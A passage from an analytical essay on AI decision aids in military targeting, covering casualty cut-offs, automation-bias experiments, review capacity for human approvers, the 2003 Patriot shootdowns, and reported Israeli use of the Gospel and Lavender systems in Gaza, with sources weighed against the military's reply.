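Assaad and Dorsey argue that one legal review before deployment is not enough for systems that learn or receive frequent updates, and that states may need to repeat it. Drinkall offers the simulated crises as a standard test for language models before deployment. Repeating this test after each update would show whether the new version chooses more harmful strikes, at least in simulation.

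The commander should also see a range. If the night density in the worked case could be anywhere from 5 to 20, the estimate runs from 4 to 15, and a single figure of 8 would not show that the cut-off lies within that range. The 2015 instruction already requires something similar for new ways of reducing harm. Staff may not present a result that relies only on an unapproved technique, and must include the standard methods in every estimate. One possible rule is to refer any strike whose upper estimate exceeds the cut-off to higher command. This would protect civilians better, but more strikes would be referred and some would be delayed. A government that found the delay unacceptable could raise the cut-off, but would have to do so openly within its own chain of command.

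Finally, software can keep a running total of estimated casualties for each day, area and operation. Suppose strikes need higher approval once the total for a week passes 50. If each strike has an estimate of 3, sixteen strikes bring the total to 48, and the seventeenth goes to a higher authority even though its own estimate is well below 5. Commanders might come to treat the 50 as an allowance. If an important target appeared late in the week, a senior officer could still approve the strike, because passing 50 only triggers a referral. The officer would need to know how reliable the estimates were, because if k is 0.5, an estimated total of 50 means about 100 actual casualties.

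## Reviewing and approving a strike

Better data and tighter control of settings reduce the number of bad recommendations, but some will still reach the officer who approves strikes. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That depends on what the officer can do before signing and how often people in that position catch the software's mistakes.

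### What makes approval a decision

For an approval to count as a decision, the officer should meet five conditions:

- *See the evidence and its age.* The officer needs the images, intercepts and reports behind the recommendation, with a date on each. Someone who sees only a score can confirm that the software produced it, but not that it is right.
- *Know how often the system is wrong.* The error rate should come from conditions like the present ones, because a system that works well in clear weather may do badly in cloud.
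- *Have enough time.* This includes time to ask for a newer image and wait for it to arrive.
- *Be able to refuse without penalty.* If officers have to justify every refusal to a superior but never an approval, they have a reason to approve.
- *Refuse sometimes.* If the recommendations contain errors and the officer never rejects any, the review is not finding them.

Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes similar tests. The operator should be able to explain why the system recommended a target and what it cannot tell apart, such as a fighter with a weapon and a civilian with a shovel. The operator also needs a realistic amount of time and the authority to reject even a recommendation with high statistical confidence. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* adds training and institutional support. Such support matters because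 an officer with formal authority to refuse may still expect to suffer for using it.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar doubts that anyone can properly review a finished target profile, because the software has already selected the details it treats as relevant and left out the context that gives them meaning. Villar has no such objection to software that only displays information and leaves people to work out who may be a lawful target. The argument is strong when officers can see only the profile. It is weaker when they can also open the original material, although even then they are unlikely to search for something they don't know is missing.

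### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Psychologists divide it into errors of *commission*, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called *algorithm aversion*.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. They gave their own answer first. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change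 their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so the group that switched most did not necessarily make the most mistakes. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, which is barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

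Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. A model that adjusts for differences between the groups predicts that, when the AI was wrong, 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public would follow it. These estimates are more useful for targeting because they give the chance that a person will accept a particular mistake.

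The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because cadets who were already right and kept their answer may have been counted as rejecting the advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 easy rounds should have had AI advice. The analysis uses 516, so it seems to cover almost all of them, including rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

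The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source of the advice as extensively tested. The description had almost no effect on the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, but the advice described as "extensively tested" was no more likely to be right in the experiment. A supplier's claims about testing could influence an approving officer in the same way.

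An older experiment more closely resembles strike planning. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested a decision aid for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. After about 90 minutes of training and a qualifying quiz, 64 engineering students chose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. Each student did this once with a plain table of options and once with symbols that ranked the computer's three best choices. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

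The ranking made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). The exact p-value may be unreliable because Cummings and Guerlain used a test for paired answers, although different students had seen the right and wrong recommendations. The result led the researchers to drop the ranking from their next prototype. The computer would still filter out missiles that could not do the job, but the operator would choose among the rest without a recommendation.

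Time pressure may add to the problem. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, 2009), participants matched missiles to missions, with tighter deadlines towards the end. They used the automation more often under pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. This supports the worry that a faster pace increases reliance on software, but it does not prove that people make worse decisions as a result.

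### What carries over to targeting

Some people who approve strikes will probably give up a correct answer because a machine recommends a wrong one, even when they could have checked. The percentages from the experiments probably do not apply to targeting, because nobody's life depended on the answers and the participants were students, cadets and members of the public. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were not yet officers. Real approvers may also have legal advisers, colleagues and more than ten seconds to decide.

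Other differences suggest that the aircraft experiments understate the problem. Participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an approving officer often starts with the recommendation. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and a system in service should be much more accurate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers who have seen a system get 50 targets right may therefore check the next one less carefully than the cadets did.

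The aircraft experiments also did not measure errors of omission, which may be just as important in targeting. Staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, and it did not.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the best-known military case of misplaced trust in automation, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot also wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Patriots apparently destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, so two of their eleven shootdowns were of friendly aircraft.

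A Patriot crew shot down the Tornado as it returned from a mission. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide whether it was a friendly bomber or an incoming missile. Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly. It found that the Patriot crew had fired because they believed they were defending themselves, and had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

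The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, according to MIT Technology Review. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. The batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking those aircraft and could have told operators to hold fire. SpaceNews reported that the panel thought Patriot had too much autonomy and wanted operators to play a greater part in choosing targets. The panel also said that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

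Patriot crews lacked several of the conditions for a real decision. They had little time, could not see evidence that other units had, and had learned to trust a system that others knew to be unreliable. More time at the same display would have helped only if they had used it to contact someone with better information. The panel accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. Largely automatic operation is much harder to justify when many friendly aircraft are in the sky.

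CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, notes that near-autonomous air defences have existed for a long time and that experience with them has been mixed. Distrusting the system can also lead to mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Crews need a way to find out when the system is wrong, and general trust or suspicion does not give them one.

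### Review time and the errors that remain

Reviewers in Gaza reportedly spent 20 seconds on some targets, the shortest review time in the table.

| Time for each recommendation | Total for 100 | Total for 1,000 | Reviewers on duty at all times to handle 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 8.3 hours | 83 hours | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 50 hours | 500 hours | 21 |

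One officer can review 100 recommendations in about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each, but would need 50 hours, more than a working week, at 30 minutes each. A headquarters that wants both careful review and a high volume of strikes therefore needs more reviewers. Keeping 21 on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 63 people, not counting cover for days off.

Even a careful review leaves errors. In the earlier hypothetical example, 26 of every 100 people the software flagged were civilians. If reviewers catch half of these errors, they reject 13 recommendations and approve 87. Of the 87 approved targets, 13 are civilians, or about 15 per cent.

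To bring the share of errors below 5 per cent, the reviewers would have to catch 23 of the 26 wrong recommendations, or almost nine in ten. They would have to be better at telling wrong ones from right ones, because general caution would not make the list safer. If reviewers who caught half the errors also rejected a tenth of the valid targets, the approved list would shrink to 79.6 on average, and its share of errors would rise slightly, to 16 per cent.

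The reviewers in this example could truthfully report that a person had examined every target and rejected 13 per cent of them. To judge the result, an outsider would also need to know how many errors the software's list originally contained.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

A *second review* can help a great deal if it is independent. If the second officer catches half of the 13 errors the first missed, 6.5 remain among 80.5 approved targets, or 8 per cent. But an officer who knows a colleague has approved the target may check less carefully. If the second officer catches only a tenth of the remaining errors, 14 per cent of the approved targets are still wrong. Two officers who rely on the same old photograph are also likely to make the same mistake. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first verdict and, where possible, use a different source. Rechecking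 the 87 approved targets at 30 minutes each would add 43.5 hours.

*Showing the evidence before the recommendation* lets officers form their own view first. The Tomahawk experiment somewhat supports this, since the ranking saved time without significantly improving accuracy and may have misled students when it was wrong. Cummings and Guerlain also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no computer advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that only present information, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding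 can make misplaced trust more likely, so adding a paragraph of reasons to a score may not help.

*Planted test cases* are recommendations that supervisors know are wrong and secretly add to the queue. They are the most direct way to measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, which was only an assumption in the calculations above. They might also keep reviewers alert, since people have been found to check consistently accurate systems less carefully, but none of the experiments described here tested this. Even 20 cases are too few for a reliable result, because a reviewer who catches 10 of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. The software must make it impossible for a planted target to reach a unit that could attack it.

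*Rejection rates* are easy to collect, but they mean little without an estimate of the error rate. If 26 per cent of a list is wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors should reject about 13 in every 100 targets. The chance of that reviewer approving 100 in a row is 0.87¹⁰⁰, or about one in a million, so such a record would be very strong evidence that the review was not working. If only 2 per cent of the list were wrong, the same reviewer would approve 100 in a row 37 per cent of the time. A low rejection rate should therefore prompt an inspection, but commanders should not set a quota for rejections. Officers who met a quota by rejecting a tenth of their cases at random would leave the share of errors among approved targets at 26 per cent.

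A *cap on volume* keeps reviews from being rushed. Ten reviewers working eight hours each, at 30 minutes a case, can handle 160 cases a day, and any further recommendations would have to wait. The evidence for caps is mainly this arithmetic and the finding that people use automation more under time pressure. Some real targets will escape as a result of the cap. A commander who finds this unacceptable can add reviewers or raise the cap, and it will be clear who made that choice.

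*Logged reasons* mainly help investigators. Marijan wants commanders, operators and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that people outside the organisation can review. Assaad and Dorsey say designers should make systems auditable from the start. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, also says designers of military decision aids have to consider accountability. A useful log would record what the officer opened, for how long, and which evidence was decisive. If officers only have to fill in a text box, they may paste the same sentence every time, though an inspector could easily spot this. The experiments described here do not show whether having to give reasons makes officers more accurate.

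Kahn and colleagues' results seem to favour *training*, because the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But the cadets also averaged 77 per cent in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and took the survey three years later. In the model that compared the groups, a stronger background in AI did not significantly predict fewer errors. The study therefore can't establish that AI training made the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's results even suggest that a short introductory course could increase reliance on AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an interface's design can bias even highly trained users such as pilots. The content of the training also matters, since the Army had trained its Patriot operators to trust the software. Officers would probably learn more by practising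 on cases that their own system got wrong.

Changing the display has the best experimental support of these remedies. A headquarters should also introduce planted cases early, because without them it cannot tell whether any of its other measures are working.

### The case for speed

Armed forces have good reasons to want fast approvals. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away within minutes, and its missiles may kill civilians. War on the Rocks also discusses the argument that an armed force may lose if it cannot match its adversaries' pace, and describes this argument as incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

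In DASH 2, a US Air Force trial, AI tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without AI, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Early findings showed that the software's error rate was about the same as that of humans, although the suppliers had built the tools in only two weeks. But if the error rate is the same, 30 times as many options will include 30 times as many wrong ones. Two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need 50 hours, so in practice software would have to select which ones the commander sees.

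War on the Rocks accepts that existing reviews cannot keep up with this pace and calls for armed forces to redesign them. It suggests using AI as a permanent *red team* to look for legal, ethical and strategic objections to every recommendation. Its example is an enemy commander in a compound who is secretly discussing a ceasefire. A strike on him might be lawful but still wreck the talks, which the target file might not mention. Software that searched more widely could warn the approving officer in time. However, a red team that uses the same database as the targeting software will miss the same errors, and officers may come to treat a lack of objections as clearance.

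Reviewers can also do much of their work before the fighting starts. Five reviewers, each working five hours a day and spending 30 minutes per target, would finish 1,000 fixed targets in 20 days. On the day of the attack, they would only have to check what had changed. At five minutes per target, that would take 83 hours, which four reviewers on duty around the clock could cover in a day.

AI could free up enough staff for this. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. A force that needs that many fewer people can spare 63 as reviewers. Qualified analysts are scarce, so it would have to train the reviewers in peacetime.

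For targets that appear only briefly, commanders can approve rules in advance instead of individual strikes. A rule might allow an attack on a particular type of missile launcher, in an uninhabited valley, during the next six hours, provided that a drone operator sees no civilian vehicles nearby. The officer on duty then has to confirm a few facts instead of studying a whole file. Advance approval works best for objects that are always military. It is much riskier when the targets are people, because a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities is a lawful target only while doing so, and that may change within hours of the approval.

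Approvals given in advance need an expiry date and a list of changes that would cancel them. For a building, the list should include signs of civilian use, such as a new public entrance or a playground, and someone should check a recent image for them before the attack. If nobody can do that in time, the target should go back for a full review.

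## AI target lists and casualty limits in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel. By Israeli counts, they killed 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. In the bombing campaign that followed, the Israeli military used software to help find targets. According to officers who took part, the military also raised the limit on how many civilians a single strike could put at risk. Much of the evidence comes from serving and former officers who spoke anonymously, so the number of officers who support each claim matters.

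### The Gospel and the supply of targets

The Gospel, *Habsora* in Hebrew, combines data from separate sources to suggest buildings and other physical objects that may be linked to an armed group. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the Gospel also recommended attacks on private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, lived.

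The evidence for the system's speed is good because Israeli commanders have described it openly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". The "machine" included a new targeting division with hundreds of officers and soldiers. One of them told +972 Magazine that they worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

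The magazine's figures for five campaigns in Gaza show how the pace changed:

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Officers who served in the earlier wars said the air force had run out of targets with military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it did not run out, and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that it had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. Faster target production seems to have removed a practical limit on the bombing.

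The Gospel may not have proposed most of those targets. In the first five days, the military classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, universities and government offices. Three intelligence sources who had worked on such targets in the past said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. If so, commanders would have had little need for AI to find the buildings. The military said it had hit Hamas assets inside them.

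### Lavender and the list of people

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described a second system, which marked people. The investigation appeared in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. According to Dawn, its sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. The magazine shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report on Lavender is not independent confirmation.

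As Fortune (2024) summarises the account, Lavender learned from data about known militants and scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects, a figure that doesn't measure how many people the army attacked.

The officers also said that the army had checked a sample and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If this means that one listed person in ten was not a militant, the full list wrongly included about 3,700 people. But "accuracy" can mean several things, as the earlier example of a 98.7 per cent accurate list showed. The people who checked the sample presumably relied on the army's intelligence too, so they could have missed any error that Lavender had inherited from it.

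According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. The best-known claim is that one officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male. At that speed, a single officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking the target's sex would remove women whom the software had marked by mistake, but not men.

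The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of a personal habit early in the war, and other people may have reviewed the same strike at a different stage. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, considers automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and tiredness as likely reasons for such hurried reviews. The officers' accounts fit the pressure explanation well, but nobody has published test results that would distinguish between the three explanations.

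In the netzpolitik.org interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue that Lavender violates the law of war. Their objection is that an army that targets everyone who scores above a cut-off, knowing that some of them are civilians, has accepted those civilians' deaths in advance. The argument is persuasive if officers treated the score as enough to justify an attack. But if an analyst investigated each person afresh, as the military maintains, the cut-off would only decide whom to investigate.

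### Attacks on homes

A third tool, *Where's Daddy?*, reportedly tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home. "It's much easier to bomb a family's home," one source said, as quoted by Common Dreams. A home is a fixed address, so a militant is easier to find there than on the move. But relatives and neighbours are also most likely to be there, so locating people this way puts more civilians in danger.

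It also makes identification errors deadlier. Suppose the army bombs 100 homes and expects ten bystanders to die in each. If one in ten of the targeted men is not a militant, ten of the strikes have no military target, and they would kill 110 civilians, including the ten misidentified men.

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the Gospel, Lavender, *Where's Daddy?* and a tool for monitoring evacuations, and found that all four relied on faulty data and rough approximations. It considered mobile-phone location data too inaccurate for military decisions, especially after the massive damage to Gaza's communications networks. A phone may be in a different building from its owner, or the owner may leave before the bomb arrives.

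Something like the second error may have happened in the Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood on 10 October 2023, when an air strike on an apartment building killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was not there at the time. It is not known whether any of these tools played a part, but one of +972 Magazine's sources said the army sometimes based strikes on a phone's approximate location to save the time needed to get a more accurate one.

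### The orders of October 2023

Two officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender had marked, and more than 100 for a senior commander. A source in the magazine's earlier investigation said the army had permitted hundreds of civilian deaths in an attempt to kill a single top commander.

The New York Times examined the casualty limits in December 2024. According to the wire story in Country News, the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select or vet targets. The details below come from other outlets' summaries of that investigation.

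Within hours of the Hamas attack, Israeli military leaders authorized mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of targets even when a strike risked killing up to 20 civilians, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). Earlier limits had ranged from zero to five, Israel Hayom (2024) reported. The change let officers attack ordinary fighters at home among their relatives, rather than only when they were alone outside. To target some senior Hamas leaders, commanders approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians.

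The two investigations agree closely on the figures of 20 and 100, and the newspaper had many more sources. Together they are fairly strong evidence that the limit rose to about 20, although they define it slightly differently. The officers who spoke to Abraham described how many deaths were permitted, while the newspaper reported how many people could be put at risk. A strike that endangers 20 people may be expected to kill fewer.

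Officers also seem to have used the Israeli limit differently from the American cut-off, which determined who had to approve a strike. One source told +972 Magazine that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", "we can act on all target files that are five or less". A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that in those operations, a home with the same rating was approved only if a senior commander lived there. On this account, the army changed both the number and what a rating allowed, so that it routinely struck houses with a junior militant and five expected deaths, which it would probably have refused to strike before.

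An order of 8 October also set a daily limit, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, according to Common Dreams. Military sources described it as a precaution to restrain the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the article on legal uncertainty discussed earlier, thought mid-level officers might instead have read it as a quota, Ynetnews reported. Ynetnews and Country News both say the daily limit was the one the leadership soon removed, while Common Dreams gives a different account.

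A daily limit of 500 endangered civilians would have been much stricter than the limit of 20 per strike. Israel bombed an average of 537 targets a day in the first five days, so the daily limit would have allowed fewer than one endangered civilian per target on average. If every strike had endangered 20 civilians, the army would have reached the daily limit after 25 strikes. After the daily limit ended, the reported orders did not cap how many civilians the army could endanger in a day. Hamas-run authorities afterwards often reported more than 500 deaths in a day, though it is unclear how many of the dead were civilians or had died on earlier days.

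The military also loosened its rules on warnings. In 2014 it gave warnings to protect civilians before attacking the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, and he survived. In 2023 it struck without warning and killed him along with 20 members of his extended family, including a baby, according to The Forward. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, confirmed publicly that it no longer fired small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". The military says it made over 25,000 live phone calls early in the war and sent millions of recorded calls, texts and leaflets to warn residents.

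The newspaper article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* uses figures from the monitoring group Airwars to show the effect of the new policy. Airwars counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count is consistent with a limit of about 20 but cannot prove it.

### Estimating who was still at home

Five of +972 Magazine's sources said each target file for a private home gave the number of civilians who might die. "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home," said one. The New York Times found that the military used a much rougher method, estimating how many civilians were present from patterns of phone use instead of the detailed surveillance of earlier campaigns. According to Nukta, the newspaper described this as a "crude statistical model".

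Such a model could underestimate how many people are in a building. In an invented example, 40 people are registered there. Phone activity in the neighbourhood has fallen by 75 per cent, so the model estimates that 40 × 0.25 = 10 residents remain, which puts the strike well within a limit of 20. But part of the fall is due to flat batteries and a damaged phone mast, and 60 per cent of the residents, or 24 people, are still there. If ten displaced relatives have joined them, the number is 34. Neighbourhood averages are also unreliable for a single building, because families who stay behind may gather in the same few homes.

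These errors mostly lead to undercounting civilians. People whose phones have stopped working appear to have left, and power cuts and network damage are most likely in the areas under heaviest attack. As with an American estimate that captures only part of the harm, the effective limit was therefore higher than 20, though nobody outside the military can calculate by how much.

The problem apparently remained in June 2025. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* cites two intelligence sources who said the army used phone patterns to mark neighbourhoods as "green", meaning cleared of residents. They said the army knew that the method was inaccurate and that many of the houses it bombed were full of people. If so, the later strikes are harder to excuse as honest mistakes than those of October 2023.

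The officer who claimed to know "exactly" and the sources who described a crude model may both have been sincere, because an officer who saw only the number in a target file could not tell how rough the method behind it was.

### The Israeli military's reply

The military rejected Abraham's account from the start. In an April 2024 statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

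Its fullest reply is a statement by the IDF (2024), the Israel Defense Forces, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. It calls two claims "completely false": that the Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously, and that the military uses them to strike targets unlawfully. Its case has four parts:

- *The systems are aids.* The Gospel suggests objects that deserve an analyst's attention. Lavender is a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It is not a list of people whom the military may attack, and neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target.
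- *Analysts verify every target.* Binding procedures require a trained analyst to examine the basis for a suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the result.
- *Commanders decide.* An operational commander, who is not the analyst, approves each strike after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice.
- *Proportionality is judged strike by strike.* Procedures require an individual assessment of the expected advantage and civilian harm, using all reasonably available information. They do not permit strikes on a whole category of targets without one.

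The military adds that the tools make analysis more precise. In a statement to the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald reprinted, it said that "if anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage". It also argues that Hamas uses civilians as human shields and places fighters and weapons among them. Several of +972 Magazine's sources agreed that Hamas deliberately endangers civilians and built its tunnels under homes to exploit the civilians' presence.

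This reply describes the military's rules, so much of it can be true even if the officers' accounts of what they did in the first weeks are accurate. An officer can approve a name in 20 seconds even when the procedure requires an independent examination. The individual assessments may also have taken place, and the limit of 20 may only have determined which officer could make them. But the reply includes no review times, rejection rates or sample results that would show how well people followed the procedures.

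The accounts conflict on two points. The statement says that the tools do not generate targets on their own, but a military spokesperson said in November 2023 that the Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". These claims can just about be reconciled if analysts checked everything the tools produced. The conflict over Lavender is more serious, because a system that scores people for likely membership does try to predict whether someone is a militant. Space War found it unclear how the military distinguished a database of suspected Hamas members from a list of potential targets, given that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas member. RUSI's analysis makes the more useful point that even a tool that only finds correlations is a decision-support system, and analysts need to understand how it works.

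### How well each claim is supported

| Claim | Main basis | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 targets in 35 days | Military figures | Its own claim |
| The Gospel speeds up target production | Named commanders, official statements and anonymous officers | Says it only makes suggestions |
| Lavender scored people and listed up to 37,000 | Six anonymous officers | Denies that it uses such a system |
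| About 10 per cent of the list was wrong | The same group, describing an internal check | Gives no error rate |
| Reviews of about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer | Says analysts examine every target |
| A limit of about 20 civilians for junior militants | Two of Abraham's officers and the New York Times investigation | Accepts that its rules changed, but says they were lawful |
| Phone-based estimates of residents | The New York Times investigation and, for 2025, two anonymous officers | Says it uses all reasonably available information |

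Serving soldiers could be punished for speaking, so the officers' anonymity is not a reason to dismiss their accounts. The accounts are detailed, and some go against the officers' own interests. But the officers may have seen only one unit's practice or wanted to discredit their superiors. The claims about Lavender would be much stronger if someone published the internal check or a sample of the review records.

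Later reporting has supported the general picture more than the individual numbers. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* (2025) uses a classified database that the army confirmed exists. In May 2025 the army recorded 7,330 militants as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, out of about 53,000 people killed. The 83 per cent figure assumes that everyone else was a civilian. The magazine's sources said the database misses some fighters, including unidentified ones, while the total death toll is probably also an undercount. The army did not dispute the findings at first, but later called the figures incorrect without providing others.

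The database covers deaths from every kind of attack, including ground fighting, and does not record which targets came from software, so it cannot show how well Lavender worked. But it makes it hard to accept the claim that the tools kept civilian harm low overall. Airwars notes in its study of October 2023 that Israeli officials also argue that the level of civilian harm is in line with comparable wars. However, a specialist at the Uppsala Conflict Data Programme, which tracks casualties worldwide, told +972 Magazine that such a high civilian share was very rare for a war as a whole.

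### Three causes of the harm

The reports point to three separate causes: a deliberate rise in the casualty limit, faster target production, and weak estimates of how many people were inside buildings. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, gives AI the largest role, arguing that it generated targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, is more cautious. It thinks the destruction might have been the same without AI, but that this is "impossible to say" because nobody can observe how the war would have gone without it.

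There is good evidence that the higher casualty limit mattered independently of the software. People ordered the higher limit, and it applied to targets from any source. Israel had also bombed family homes on a large scale in 2014, long before its commanders described producing 100 targets a day. With the same software but a limit of zero to five, many strikes on junior militants at home would have needed a special decision or would not have happened.

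The software also mattered, because a higher casualty limit has little effect if the air force has no targets to strike. According to Israel Hayom, the military turned to a new AI system after it had used up its existing database of vetted targets. More analysts could have found further targets by hand, but probably far more slowly. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Washington Post that lower regard for civilian casualties, faster targeting and doubts about accuracy had combined to raise the death toll.

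Because these causes multiply each other, no one can divide the deaths neatly between them. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes a day, each with one expected civilian death. Making 400 strikes a day would alone add 300 deaths, and allowing an average of three deaths per strike would alone add 200. Doing both gives 400 × 3 = 1,200 deaths a day, an increase of 1,100. Of that increase, 600 deaths occur only because the two changes happen together. If the real harm were also twice the estimate, the total would be 2,400 deaths a day.

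For Gaza, the pace of strikes is known and the limit on civilian casualties is fairly well established, but neither the average expected harm per strike nor the error in the estimates is public. The effect of weak estimates is therefore the hardest factor to judge. They could account for few deaths if officers foresaw and accepted most of them, as some of the sources suggest, or for many if phone data regularly made full buildings look nearly empty.

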